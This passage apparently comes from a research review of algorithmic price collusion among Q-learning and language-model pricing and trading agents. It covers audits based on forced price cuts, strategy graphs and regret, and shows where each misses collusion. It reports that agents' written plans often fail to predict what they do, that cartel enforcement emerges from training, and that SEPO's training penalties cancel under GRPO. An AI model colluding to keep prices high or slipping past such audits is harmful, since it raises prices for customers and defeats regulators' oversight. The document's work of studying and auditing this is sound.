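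That is enough under Tran and Yu's definition of collusion, but not under the stricter one that requires the threat of punishment to be credible, meaning that carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found no evidence of credible threats among pairs of pretrained pricing policies, but some of its Q-learning policies kept colluding with the opponent best able to exploit them. A frozen policy punishes even when doing so is against its interest, so the punishment can deter a rival without being credible.

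Luo and colleagues find that opponent by calculating the best possible long-run strategy against a fixed policy. This covers deviations that a single forced price cut leaves out, including repeated ones. These matter because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best deviation was often profitable when the usual one-period cut was not. The calculation requires knowing what the fixed policy does in every situation, which is practical for a policy stored as a small table but not for a language model whose input is a long history.

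### Punishment that a forced cut can miss

A rival may ignore small deviations and punish only large ones. Tran and Yu told one pair of Qwen3-8B traders to keep to the cartel's order size and to ignore small excesses. The most profitable one-period deviation was not far above the limit, so the other trader responded by only 0.10 and cheating was still profitable. After a much larger deviation, it responded by 0.19 and the cheating trader lost heavily. A test with only the smaller deviation would have missed a threat that deterred larger ones.

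Rare punishment is also hard to detect. Suppose a rival matches one cut in ten and otherwise lowers its price by 0.41 of the cut, as a best responder would. Its average response would be about 0.47, which is 0.06 above the baseline. Tran and Yu's tests of open-weight pricing models could reliably detect only responses at least 0.10 to 0.32 above the baseline, depending on the model. A test that cuts the price for one period can also miss a rival that punishes only repeated cheating, and it will miss any punishment that starts after the last recorded period.

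Some agents cannot be copied, for example because an outside company runs them in a live market. Tran and Yu suggest rebuilding the market in a sandbox, or forcing price cuts in some of several similar markets and comparing them with the rest. Both methods would be less precise than testing a copy. A sandbox also has to reproduce everything the agent responds to, such as its notes and earlier prices.

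### Mapping every response

An auditor who can look up what a frozen pricing policy would charge in any situation doesn't need to choose which price cut to force. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) maps all the responses. Each point on the map is a possible pair of prices from the last period, and an arrow leads from it to the pair that the two policies would charge next. Following the arrows from any point eventually leads to a price pair that repeats forever or to a cycle of several pairs.

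With three possible prices per firm, there are nine points, one for each pair of prices. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine arrows lead to the pair of low prices. In one collusive equilibrium, both firms normally charge the high price. If either firm departs from it, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. Seven arrows therefore lead to the pair of low prices. The other two lead to the pair of high prices, one from the pair of low prices and one from the pair of high prices itself.

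Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this difference without using prices, costs or demand estimates. One measure counts the points whose route to the final outcome passes through the busiest point on the way. It is 8 in this collusive example and 1 in the competitive one. Another counts the arrows leading directly into the final outcome, including the arrow from that outcome to itself. It is 2 in the collusive example and 9 in the competitive one.

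The route measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the profit index across all 101 equilibria of the three-price game, and 0.67 across 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with fifteen prices. The correlation was close to zero among learners that placed little weight on the future, few of which earned much more than competitive profits.

These measures miss permanent punishment. Under a grim trigger, no route leads back to the high-price outcome, so it becomes an isolated point on the map, and the measures describe only the largest connected part. Of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify as competitive, 27 contain an isolated high-price outcome that the measures miss. The Q-learners rarely produced this pattern, but an auditor could not assume that the same would be true of other agents.

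There is also no general cutoff above which a map indicates collusion, and a busy point may only reflect arbitrary responses in situations that training rarely reached. Mapping quickly becomes impractical as the market or the firms' memory grows. If each of $n$ firms has $m$ prices and remembers $l$ periods, the map has $m^{nl}$ points. With two firms and fifteen prices, one period of memory gives 225 points and eight periods give more than $10^{18}$. The method also requires each policy to always give the same answer in the same situation, which a language model that samples its answers does not do.

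### High prices without a threat

Even a perfect test for punishment can miss harm to customers. In half of the setups that Arslan and colleagues studied, the agents could not see their rivals' prices, so they could not punish price cuts, but prices still settled above the competitive level.

A regret audit measures how much more a seller could have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the two-firm quantity example, a firm at the cartel quantity has a regret of about 0.016 per period, which is the extra profit from its most profitable deviation. Because the calculation holds the rival's behaviour fixed, regret is the same for the threat cartel and the stuck pair.

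In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed an audit based on a version of regret. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, it applies a statistical test to data that the pricing algorithms collect. Arslan and colleagues did not run that audit, but they checked for profitable price cuts where agents could not see their rivals' prices. A four-step cut immediately raised profit in 80% of cases among agents that always had the same partner and in 60% among agents that kept changing partners. A check for regret would therefore flag most of these prices, which a punishment test could never flag.

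An auditor cannot tell from regret what keeps prices high, or whether a remedy should remove a threat or correct a mistake. A seller that misjudges demand and charges far above the monopoly price has high regret without colluding with anyone. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* also shows theoretically that prices can rise even when one seller's algorithm has no swap regret, and an audit of that seller alone would find little wrong. To measure regret, the auditor must also estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices, which is difficult if the seller has tried few of them.

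### Past prices and written plans

When auditors cannot intervene, they may have to rely on the prices agents charged and the text they wrote. Fish and colleagues examined correlations between each agent's price and its rival's previous price, as well as agents' written plans that mentioned price wars. Tran and Yu ran the same pricing setup with other models and compared the price correlations with the results of forcing 10% price cuts.

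| Agent | Response to a forced cut | Best responder's response | Coefficient on rival's previous price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-20b, current profit only | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The model with the largest coefficient, gpt-oss-120b, responded to a forced price cut much as a best responder would. GPT-5.2 was the only model that clearly punished the cut, but its coefficient was smaller. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b had about the same coefficient as GPT-4 in the original study, yet it barely reacted to a cut. Correlations can't show whether punishment enforces high prices when both firms keep charging the same price, as a successful cartel would.

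Separating price rises from price cuts in the records doesn't settle whether punishment enforces high prices. GPT-5.2 followed its rival's price cuts by 0.44 and price rises by 0.18, as one would expect from an agent that matches only cuts. But with eight sessions the difference was not statistically significant, and agents told to consider only current profit also followed cuts.

Written threats are not reliable evidence of punishment either. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its answers and did retaliate. Qwen3-8B with reasoning, under a different prompt, mentioned them in about 15%, but when a rival cut its price to the best response, it followed by only 0.25, no more than a best responder would. The agents that Fish and colleagues studied also expressed worries about price wars in their plans, but this does not show that they would start one.

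Proposals to cooperate can be just as misleading. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders exchange messages, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together, excluding periods when the asset's value was zero. But the traders often suggested buying or selling together, which moves the price against both of them. A cartel would trade less, but these traders traded far more aggressively than competitors would. No message threatened a trader who ordered too much, and the traders did not respond to forced deviations.

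An agent's written plan may not predict what it does, even when the plan contains an explicit rule. One GPT-5.2 agent's plan included the rule "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". In one of the two sessions that had settled at cartel-like prices, Tran and Yu restored the agents' prices, histories and written plans, then changed only the sentence that stated their goal. With the original goal of long-run profit, the rival matched forced price cuts almost exactly, with a response of 0.99. With the goal of current profit alone, its response fell to 0.40, slightly below a best responder's 0.43, although its plan still contained the matching rule.

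## What reward alone teaches agents in markets

In social dilemmas, language models trained on their own reward learned to defect against each other, which among sellers would mean competitive prices. In the best-known experiments on learning sellers, prices instead rose above the competitive level, but those sellers used lookup tables, not language models. Recent experiments suggest that what a language-model seller learns depends heavily on the rival it trains against and on which prices it happens to try.

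### Sellers that learn from a table

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each situation $s$ and price $a$. The number estimates the discounted profit from charging $a$ now and the best-rated prices afterwards. When the seller earns $r$ and moves to situation $s'$, it updates only the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

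The learning rate $\alpha$ is typically 0.15 in these experiments. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and it does so less often as training goes on. Over millions of periods, it tries every price on its list many times.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that such sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the sellers had different costs or demand and when their number changed. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) adds some theoretical support by proving that Q-learners can learn to cooperate in the game where policy gradients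 led language models to defect. It also reports the same result in experiments with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network.

Later work traced some of these high prices to quirks of learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the punishment pattern in pairs that had trained together, but when they paired frozen agents from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%. They found that nothing carried over to the new rival, though a general habit of punishing price cuts should have been some use. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a simpler way to reach high prices, in which sellers keep charging whatever they were charging when they stopped experimenting. Like the stuck pair, these sellers charge high prices without any threat.

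The Q-learning traders that Tran and Yu studied also came close to cartel behaviour, but because noisy profits discouraged them from placing large orders. Random orders from uninformed traders make profits noisy, especially on large orders. After some bad luck with a large order, a trader rates it poorly and stops placing it, so the estimate never recovers. When one trader deviated, the other never responded, and the deviation gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. A Q-learner with no rival also traded too little. When Tran and Yu updated the estimates for all possible orders in every period, the outcome index fell from 0.86 to −0.10, about the competitive level.

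### One language model, three training rivals

Tran and Yu also trained language models with GRPO in the two-firm pricing game. In most runs, the model was Qwen3-0.6B and its only reward was its own profit. Each update used four groups of eight episodes, each 16 periods long.

The rival was either a copy of the model or one of two fixed scripts. The tit-for-tat script opened at the monopoly price of 1.925 and then copied the model's last price. The cheater script also charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it undercut that price by 10% to 25% about half the time. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%.

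| Trained against | Price index | Profit (competition = 1) | Other copy's response per unit of the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater (first of nine runs) | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The gain covers nine periods, discounted by 5% per period, in units of one period's competitive profit.

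In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the competitive mark-up of 0.47. It set all but 2 of 8,000 prices this way, regardless of what the other copy charged. A version trained to value only current profit learned nearly the same rule. Copies of one model don't systematically undercut each other, so self-play gave the model no reason to respond to its rival's price.

Against a rival that plays tit-for-tat, a model that values later profits does better by keeping its price high. Cutting its price 10% below the monopoly price gains the model 0.31 of one period's competitive profit. When the rival copies the cut in the next period, the model loses 0.45 of that profit, or 0.41 after applying the discount factor of 0.9 used in training. The model therefore learned to keep its price high, while a version that valued only current profit kept undercutting until it reached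 the competitive price.

The model learned to avoid punishment from the tit-for-tat script, but the script never cuts its price first, so the model had no chance to learn how to respond to a price cut. When two copies of the model played each other, both charged exactly twice their cost, and neither responded when the other undercut it. This happened in all three training runs.

The trading market gave a similar result. A scripted trader punished large orders for three periods, and by the end of training the forward-looking models triggered that punishment in at most 1.3% of periods. Two copies of one of these models then traded near the cartel level, with an index of 0.95, but neither responded when the other deviated.

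Against the cheater, the model learned to copy the rival's last price. This is immediately profitable, because the cheater returns to the monopoly price whether or not the model matches its cut, and matching wins back customers if the cheater cuts again. When two such models compete, both play tit-for-tat, so cutting prices is no longer profitable. Training a model to compete with a cheater can therefore produce one that enforces high prices against copies of itself, although its reward does not specify this.

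Prices and profits do not distinguish these enforcers from the models trained against tit-for-tat, since pairs of either kind charge twice their cost. Tran and Yu put one of each in the same market. When the tit-for-tat-trained model cut its price, the cheater-trained model matched the cut, and the model that cut first lost 0.49. When the cheater-trained model cut its price, the other did not respond, and the cheater-trained model gained 0.40.

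### How well price matching enforces a cartel

Price matching is a weak form of enforcement at these prices. When both firms charge 2.00, a firm that cuts to 1.80 gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit. If it then returns to 2.00 while its rival copies the cut, it loses 0.434. If both firms keep copying each other's last price, the lower price passes back and forth, so gains and losses alternate. The discounted total is

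$$\frac{0.395 - 0.434\,\delta}{1-\delta^2},$$

which is negative only if $\delta$ exceeds about 0.91.

At $\delta = 0.95$ the firm that cuts its price eventually loses 0.18. But the test covers nine periods, and the firm gains in the first and last, so the test would record a gain of 0.20. So whether a run counts as enforced can depend on when the measurement stops. In the runs that counted as enforced, the other copy's price was usually still lower after eight periods, which made the cut more costly.

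Even a rival that fully matches a small price cut does not punish the firm that made it. A price of twice the cost is slightly above the monopoly price, so both firms earn more if both lower their prices a little. In the first run, cuts of 2% and 5% were profitable, while a 20% cut lost 1.22 at the training discount rate.

The nine runs against the cheater differed only in their random seeds, but the resulting models behaved differently when each was paired with a copy of itself. Four pairs charged high prices and made a 10% price cut unprofitable, two of them narrowly. Three charged high prices without making the cut unprofitable. Prices collapsed in the other two pairs. In one of these, the copies undercut each other until they were selling below cost, although that model's prices and profits in training had looked like the others'. With only nine runs, the share of runs that would produce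 models that enforce high prices could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

Further self-play did not strengthen the enforcement. After 50 more updates, copies of the first model still charged twice their cost, but a copy that cut its price by 10% now gained 0.08. All samples in each group earned the same reward, so reward no longer affected training.

### The price war that no model found

The cheater stops cheating for ten periods if the model responds to a cheat with a price at least 0.10 below both the competitive price and the cheater's own price. Each such price war costs the model 27% of one period's competitive profit. Over a 16-period episode, however, responding this way earns 15% more than never responding, while matching the cheater's price earns about 9% more than never responding. None of the nine runs learned to undercut the cheater this way.

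Delayed rewards do not explain the failure. Tran and Yu calculated that replacing one match with a war early in an episode would add about one period's competitive profit to the credited reward. In a GRPO group with seven matches and one war, that would give the war an advantage of +0.875 and each match −0.125 before scaling, so training would strongly reinforce the war.

The models almost never answered a cheat with a price war, doing so only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers per run. If all eight episodes in a group face the same cheat, only about one group in 220 to 1,000 would contain a price war. In the other groups, matching is compared only with similar answers, so training gets no information about price wars. If all the answers in a group are the same, the group gives no gradient, as with the stuck pair.

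PPO failed too, even though its learned baseline can still give a gradient when all the samples agree, so the missing gradient is not the only problem. Across three runs, PPO also learned to match. It sampled the war 11 to 24 times in about 30,000 answers, and neither algorithm can reinforce an action that the model hardly ever takes.

The prompt partly explains why matching was easier to find. It shows the rival's last price, which the model can copy, but no price low enough for a price war. Tran and Yu tested this by adding the line "Reference price: 1.34", which is low enough to count as a price war against any cheat. Most trained models opened at 1.34 even though nobody had cheated, and 12 of 19 held it in at least 90% of periods, so they were copying the price rather than using it as a punishment.

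Making the answers more random did not solve the problem either. In a version where war cost less, Tran and Yu increased the training bonus for randomness fivefold. Wars rose from 0.6% to 1.9% of answers, but the model never adopted the strategy, and its answers eventually became unreadable. Larger untrained models were no more likely to try it. The four larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, started a war twice in 31,543 responses to cheating.

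When the rival undercut them more often and more deeply, the models gave up on high prices altogether instead of learning to punish it with a price war. In the most extreme version, they priced competitively even though the price war would have earned them 19% more. Customers can therefore benefit when models fail to discover a punishment.

Table-based Q-learners did find the price war, because they tried every available price many times. Tran and Yu trained 50 of them against the same cheater for three million periods, about thirty times the language models' experience. Of these, 49 answered at least a tenth of cheats with a price war. With 100,000 or 300,000 periods, only one in 50 used it at all. When no allowed price was low enough for a war, the Q-learners learned only to match.

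### What happens when training includes the war

To test whether lack of exploration was the cause, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war, and updated the model as if it had chosen the war. For the first 70 to 90 updates, the model rarely started price wars on its own. By the end, they made up 30% to 58% of its own responses to cheating in all four runs. The cheater cheated less than half as often, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the competitive level.

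The models learned price wars from receiving credit for them in training, not just from experiencing the benefits. When Tran and Yu forced the wars but left them out of the training update, the model kept matching prices. When they forced the same low price even though nobody had cheated, the model learned to charge it unprovoked. When prices were set at random, with about four in ten low enough for a price war, the model learned the war in two of three runs. Broader exploration can therefore teach a model to punish cheating without an expert choosing the punishment.

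But three of the four models learned to start a price war only in situations like those in training. Two associated it with a cut from the monopoly price, where the cheater always started in training. Another relied on the period number in its prompt. It answered a 20% cut in period 3 with a price war but only followed the same cut in period 51, well past the 16 periods of a training episode. When copies of these three models settled on a price of twice their cost, they matched a 10% cut for one period, and the cut was profitable.

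The remaining model used price wars more generally. Its copies responded to a 10% price cut with a larger one, and the firm that cut first lost profit equal to 2.17 periods of competitive profit. This stronger threat was also risky. In one of 40 sessions, prices that had drifted apart in the first few periods set off a price war that left both copies pricing at cost.

When 3 in every 100 answers to a cheat were forced to be price wars, one pair of copies did even worse. They started at twice their cost and gradually undercut each other until they entered a price war, and the price reached zero in 38 of 40 sessions.

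The counts below combine the main experiments. A pair counts as keeping high prices if its index was at least 0.5, and as enforcing them if, when one copy cut its price by 10%, the other followed and the cut lost money.

| Learner and training rival | Runs | Learned the war | Kept high prices | Enforced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, tit-for-tat | 3 | Not applicable | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheater | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
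| The same, trained with PPO | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, cheater | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, cheater | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheater with forced wars | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Q-learning, cheater | 50 | 49 | 14 | 10 |

Agents that learned to punish the scripted cheater did not reliably enforce high prices when paired with copies of themselves. Most of the Q-learners used the price war in training, but most pairs of them settled near the competitive price.

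### High prices between permanent partners

Arslan and colleagues, whose agents reached high prices even without seeing their rivals' prices, tested whether it matters that the same two agents keep meeting. In each training run, four agents set prices in 16 two-firm markets for 8,000 rounds. In half the runs, each agent kept one partner throughout. In the other half, the agents switched partners at random whenever an episode ended, which happened every 50 rounds on average.

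Arslan and colleagues also varied whether agents saw their rivals' prices and whether they could send short messages. This gave eight combinations, each run five times, for 40 runs. They registered the main comparison before starting the confirmatory runs.

Agents with a permanent partner earned more than agents without one in all 20 paired comparisons. Averaged over training, the difference was 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, with a 95% interval of 20% to 35%. They also settled on higher prices, by 17% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

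Permanent partners also earned more than agents that switched partners when hidden prices made punishment impossible. Their average profit index was 0.53, compared with 0.23 for agents that switched. Both groups had started at 0.39, so about half of the difference came from permanent partners earning more than at the start, and the rest from the other agents becoming more competitive.

The higher prices hurt customers. Late in training, with prices hidden and no messages, customers' surplus was 0.54 with permanent partners and 0.63 with changing ones, compared with 0.715 under competition and 0.327 under monopoly.

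The effect lasted longer when prices were hidden. In that condition, permanent partners ended training with a profit index 0.52 higher than agents that switched partners. With visible prices, the difference was 0.15 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Arslan and colleagues then ran the table-based part of the agent for a million rounds. A gap of 0.59 remained with hidden prices, but it shrank to 0.08 with visible prices because agents that switched partners also reached high profits. Most of these longer visible-price runs ended with a pattern of punishment, so agents that show no clear evidence of punishment after 8,000 rounds might still develop it later.

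### Coupled learning

The leading explanation for these high prices is that repeated meetings link what two agents learn. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* calls this spontaneous coupling and gives the example of two firms that have no costs and can charge either 0.5 or 2. Each firm learns to value the high price at 1 if both keep charging it, and the low price at 5/8 if both charge that instead.

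Suppose the firms fall into a period of charging the low price, 0.5. A Q-learner updates its profit estimate only for the price it charges, so its estimate for the high price, 2, does not change. That estimate still reflects times when both firms charged 2, so it stays above the estimate for 0.5. The firms eventually return to the high price without needing to threaten each other.

If the firms updated both estimates every period, each would learn that charging 2 does badly against a rival charging 0.5. Their estimates for the high price would fall, and the coupling would disappear. Learning too little about alternatives can therefore help keep prices high, whereas in the experiments with the cheater it prevented language models from finding a punishment.

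Arslan and colleagues suggested coupling as an explanation after seeing most of their main results, then tested it with a plain Q-learner. Coupling requires the same agents to keep meeting, so re-pairing should make no difference if there are only two agents. The difference was close to zero with two agents. It was also slightly negative with a learner that updated every price. But that learner's profits stayed about a third of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, while Arslan and colleagues had expected them to be near the competitive level.

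A mistake in the code produced another comparison. Agents that each had about three permanent partners scored 0.05 higher on the profit index than agents that switched partners, and the true difference could be zero. Agents with one permanent partner scored 0.23 higher than those that switched. Facing a single rival therefore seems to matter more than how long each pairing lasts.

If coupling is responsible, permanent partners should also develop similar tables. When prices were hidden, partners' tables did become more alike than those of agents that had not been paired. In 25 further sets of runs, however, the tables of agents that had never met were also slightly correlated, about half as strongly as those of partners. The tests do not rule out another explanation, which is that an agent that meets several rivals learns to respond to their average price, and this may be more competitive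 than one partner's price.

### What set the prices

The partner experiment provides little evidence about language models trained by reinforcement learning, because the Q-learning table set the prices, not the attached language model (Qwen2.5-0.5B). The table scored its top price at least 16.5 points above every other price. The language model could change the gap between two prices' scores by at most 11 points, so it could never change which price scored highest.

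Arslan and colleagues confirmed this by removing the language model's influence in one arrangement. The difference between agents with permanent partners and agents with changing partners was 0.204 without that influence and 0.206 with it. When they reduced the table's weight until the language model's choice overrode the table's about 79% of the time, the difference was still 0.159, but profits fell in both groups. Most of the remaining difference arose because agents with changing partners set lower prices.

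The language model did not learn to collude when trained by policy gradient without the table. Its profit index was 0.18 with permanent partners and 0.11 with changing ones. None of the 48 tests of these agents met the researchers' criteria for collusion, which required high profits shared fairly evenly and a pattern of punishment.

The learning rule, more than the language model, may explain the lack of collusion. Arslan and colleagues trained a simplified, table-based agent with policy gradients and again found no collusion in 265 final tests. Q-learning with the same table did find collusive outcomes. Policy gradients may still be able to produce collusion, since Tran and Yu used them to train the models that matched price cuts. But those models learned from scripts that rewarded high prices or matching, while Arslan and colleagues' agents had to discover collusion together.

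Policy gradients can sometimes preserve existing collusion. When Arslan and colleagues started gradient-trained agents in a collusive arrangement, the agents kept it in all 80 tests if their choices were nearly deterministic. With more random choices, they lost it in all five runs. In a separate test, self-play ended the arrangement within 250 rounds when the language model alone set the price. Developers cannot count on further training to remove collusion from a model that already colludes, especially if the model rarely varies its answers.

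### Larger models and larger markets

The training results come from models far smaller than the ones companies are likely to use as pricing agents. Tran and Yu trained models with up to four billion parameters and found no simple effect of size. All three runs of Qwen3-4B learned to match the cheater's price cuts. When copies of each trained model were then paired, one pair settled near the competitive price and the other two kept prices high, but only one of those two enforced the high prices. Both runs of Qwen3-1.7B ended near the competitive price.

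Some of the learned rules also depended on the scale of prices, so a model might enforce a cartel when prices are in dollars but not when they are in yen. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, two of the seven high-price pairs trained with GRPO against the cheater set prices well below the competitive level. All three pairs trained with PPO also stopped charging high prices.

A stronger model might work out that a price war would deter a cheater, and try price wars often enough for training to reinforce them. The prompted GPT-5.2 agents already matched price cuts without market training. Tran and Yu did not train a model that strong, so their finding that small models rarely try price wars may not apply to it.

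Changing the prompt instead of the weights may make coordination easier to find. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) repeatedly revised a prompt shared by competing pricing agents. The revised prompts led to steadier prices and to profits that were more even and closer to the monopoly level. The behaviour carried over to new markets with different demand. The prompts described ways to coordinate, such as keeping a stable discount relative to the rival. A change to a shared prompt reaches every agent at once, so this search can test joint changes that agents learning separately would rarely make.

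There is even less evidence on markets with more than two sellers. Tran and Yu trained their pricing models with a single rival, and each market in the partner experiment had only two firms. With several rivals, an agent that copies "the other firm's price" would need a rule for choosing which rival to copy. Matching one firm's cut would also punish firms that had kept their prices high.

Calvano and colleagues found high prices among more than two Q-learners. Zai and Berry studied deep Q-learning in wireless markets with one established provider and several entrants. They found that congestion could strengthen or weaken collusion, depending on the algorithm and on whether firms chose prices or quantities. Neither group trained language models, so it is unknown whether training on reward alone would teach three or more of them to keep prices high.

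## Penalising exploitation, collusion and outside harm during training

Reward-only training ignores what an agent's actions cost others, so an obvious remedy is to subtract that cost from the reward. Arumugam and colleagues propose this in Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization, or SEPO, which trains a language model on its payoff minus three weighted penalties:

$$J(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e\, e(\pi) - \lambda_c\, c(\pi) - \lambda_x\, x(\pi).$$

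Here $u$ is the payoff, $e$ is exploitability, $c$ is collusion, $x$ is externality, and each $\lambda$ is the weight on a penalty. SEPO trains the model with GRPO, which learns only from differences between the runs in a group. A penalty can therefore steer the model only if the model's actions make the penalty differ between those runs. SEPO's penalties, as published, don't meet this condition.

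### Opponents and games

The agent earns its payoff by playing against a training pool of scripted opponents. Its games against an exploit pool of hostile scripts determine $e$, and its games with a collusive pool of willing partners determine $c$. All five games have two players, and Arumugam and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

| Game | Rules | Exploit pool | Collusive pool | $\lambda_e, \lambda_c, \lambda_x$ |
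|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 rounds, with the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 used earlier | Always defects; alternates | Always cooperates | 2.4, 1.0, 1.8 |
| Auction | 6 rounds; the item is worth 2 or 4 to each bidder, and bids are 1, 2 or 3 | Always bids 3 | Bids low | 1.2, 1.0, 1.8 |
| Simple negotiation | 4 rounds; both demand a share of 10 points and get nothing if the demands exceed 10 | Demands 7; demands 8 | Demands 5 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.8 |
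| Multi-item negotiation | 4 rounds; three kinds of item with private values | Demands everything; demands all of its two best kinds | Makes fair demands | 3.0, 2.0, 1.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 6 hands with a jack, a queen and a king; one chip to enter and one to bet | Plays near equilibrium; always bets | None | 1.5, 0, 0 |

Arumugam and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, two models with about four billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate scripted expert play and was then trained with SEPO for up to 100 steps.

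They require each script to belong to only one pool, and call any overlap a bug that "nullifies the safety gradient". Their list breaks this rule in three of the five games. In the simple negotiation, for example, the opponent that demands 8 is in both the training pool and the exploit pool, so the agent can learn to handle it from payoff alone.

### What the penalties measure

The exploitability penalty grows when hostile opponents take advantage of the agent. It doesn't penalise the agent for taking advantage of others, and the payoff term rewards the agent for doing so, although Arumugam and colleagues list "exploiting weaker opponents" among the failures they want to prevent.

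They also define exploitability in two ways, as the gap between the opponent's payoff and a fair payoff, and as the gap between the opponent's payoff and the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with a defector gets 0 and the defector gets 5, while the fair payoff is 3. The agent's exploitability is therefore 2 by the first definition and 5 by the second. The untrained Qwen model scored 5.000, so the published results must be based on the second definition.

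An agent can score well by that measure just by refusing to deal. The hostile opponents in the simple negotiation demand 7 or 8 points, which leaves the agent at most 3, so they finish at least 4 points ahead whenever there is a deal. An exploit score of zero therefore means that the agent never reached a deal with either of them. Demanding exactly what the opponent leaves would give the opponent 7 points and the agent 3, so it wouldn't produce a score of zero, though Arumugam and colleagues attribute Gemma's zero before training to that strategy.

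The externality penalty in both negotiations is the share of talks that break down. A breakdown leaves both negotiators with nothing and affects nobody else, so the penalty does not measure an externality in the usual sense. The penalty also conflicts with the exploitability penalty, which is lowest when the agent refuses deals with hard bargainers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the externality is the shortfall from the best joint payoff, and again only the players bear it.

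The seller is an outsider in the auction, but the penalty excludes the seller's losses. It measures inefficiency, which occurs when the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Suppose both bidders value the item at 4 and agree to bid 1 instead of 3. The seller loses 2 and the bidders gain 2 between them. The measured externality is still zero because the bidders value the item equally.

Only the collusion penalty could detect this. Arumugam and colleagues describe it as the rate of harmful coordination with a willing partner, but they give no formula and never report its value. In the auction, the partner always makes the low bid of 1. A selfish bidder who values the item at 2 does best against that partner by bidding 1 too, so a simple count of joint low bids would include ordinary best responses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the "collusive" partner always cooperates. Cooperating with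 it harms nobody, and defecting against it is exploitation, so it's unclear what the collusion penalty would count.

### A penalty that every run shares

Better measures would not fix SEPO, because GRPO removes any penalty that is the same for every run in a group. Let run $k$ earn payoff $u_k$ and let every run pay the same penalty $P$. The average reward also falls by $P$, so

$$(u_k - P) - (\bar{u} - P) = u_k - \bar{u}.$$

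The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every advantage is the same as under reward-only training.

Suppose a model writes two sales pitches for one product. The honest pitch earns 1, and the exaggerated pitch earns 3 but harms buyers by 4. The average payoff is 2, so the exaggerated pitch has an advantage of +1 before scaling, and training makes exaggeration more likely. If the trainer subtracts the average harm of 2 from both payoffs, the rewards become −1 and 1, and exaggeration still has an advantage of +1, as it would if the trainer subtracted 2,000 from both.

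SEPO's reward formula and its step-by-step algorithm both use a shared penalty, $P$. The algorithm computes $P$ once for each training opponent, before the runs to which it assigns credit, and subtracts the same value from the reward for each of those runs. Arumugam and colleagues recognise that a constant penalty cancels when GRPO compares whole games. They therefore compare the runs round by round, arguing that the penalty no longer cancels because payoffs differ between rounds.

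However, it still does. The algorithm compares each run with the others at the same round, and at that round they all pay the same $P$. Take two runs of two rounds each against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A: cooperates twice | 3 | 3 |
| Run B: defects, then cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Run B's advantage, no penalty | 5 − 4 = +1 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
| Run B's advantage, shared penalty of 2 | 3 − 2 = +1 | −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 |

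Comparing round by round also creates a new problem, because the algorithm credits each action only with the payoff from its own round. Run A earns 6 points in total and run B earns 5, so run B's opening defection was a mistake. But the algorithm gives that defection positive credit and counts the loss it caused against run B's cooperation in round 2. The learner therefore behaves as if the discount factor were zero, which removes the incentive to cooperate with an opponent that retaliates.

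### A penalty from separate games

Elsewhere, Arumugam and colleagues describe a different method that gives each run its own exploitability penalty, based on games against freshly sampled opponents. These penalties vary between runs, so they don't cancel. But they come from other games, so they don't depend on the actions that GRPO credits.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set out the rule that makes this a problem. A number that doesn't depend on the chosen action contributes nothing to the policy gradient on average, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and raising some must lower others. If $e_k$ is independent of action $a_k$, then

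$$\mathbb{E}\left[e_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_k)\right] = \mathbb{E}[e_k]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_k)\right] = \mathbb{E}[e_k]\cdot 0 = 0.$$

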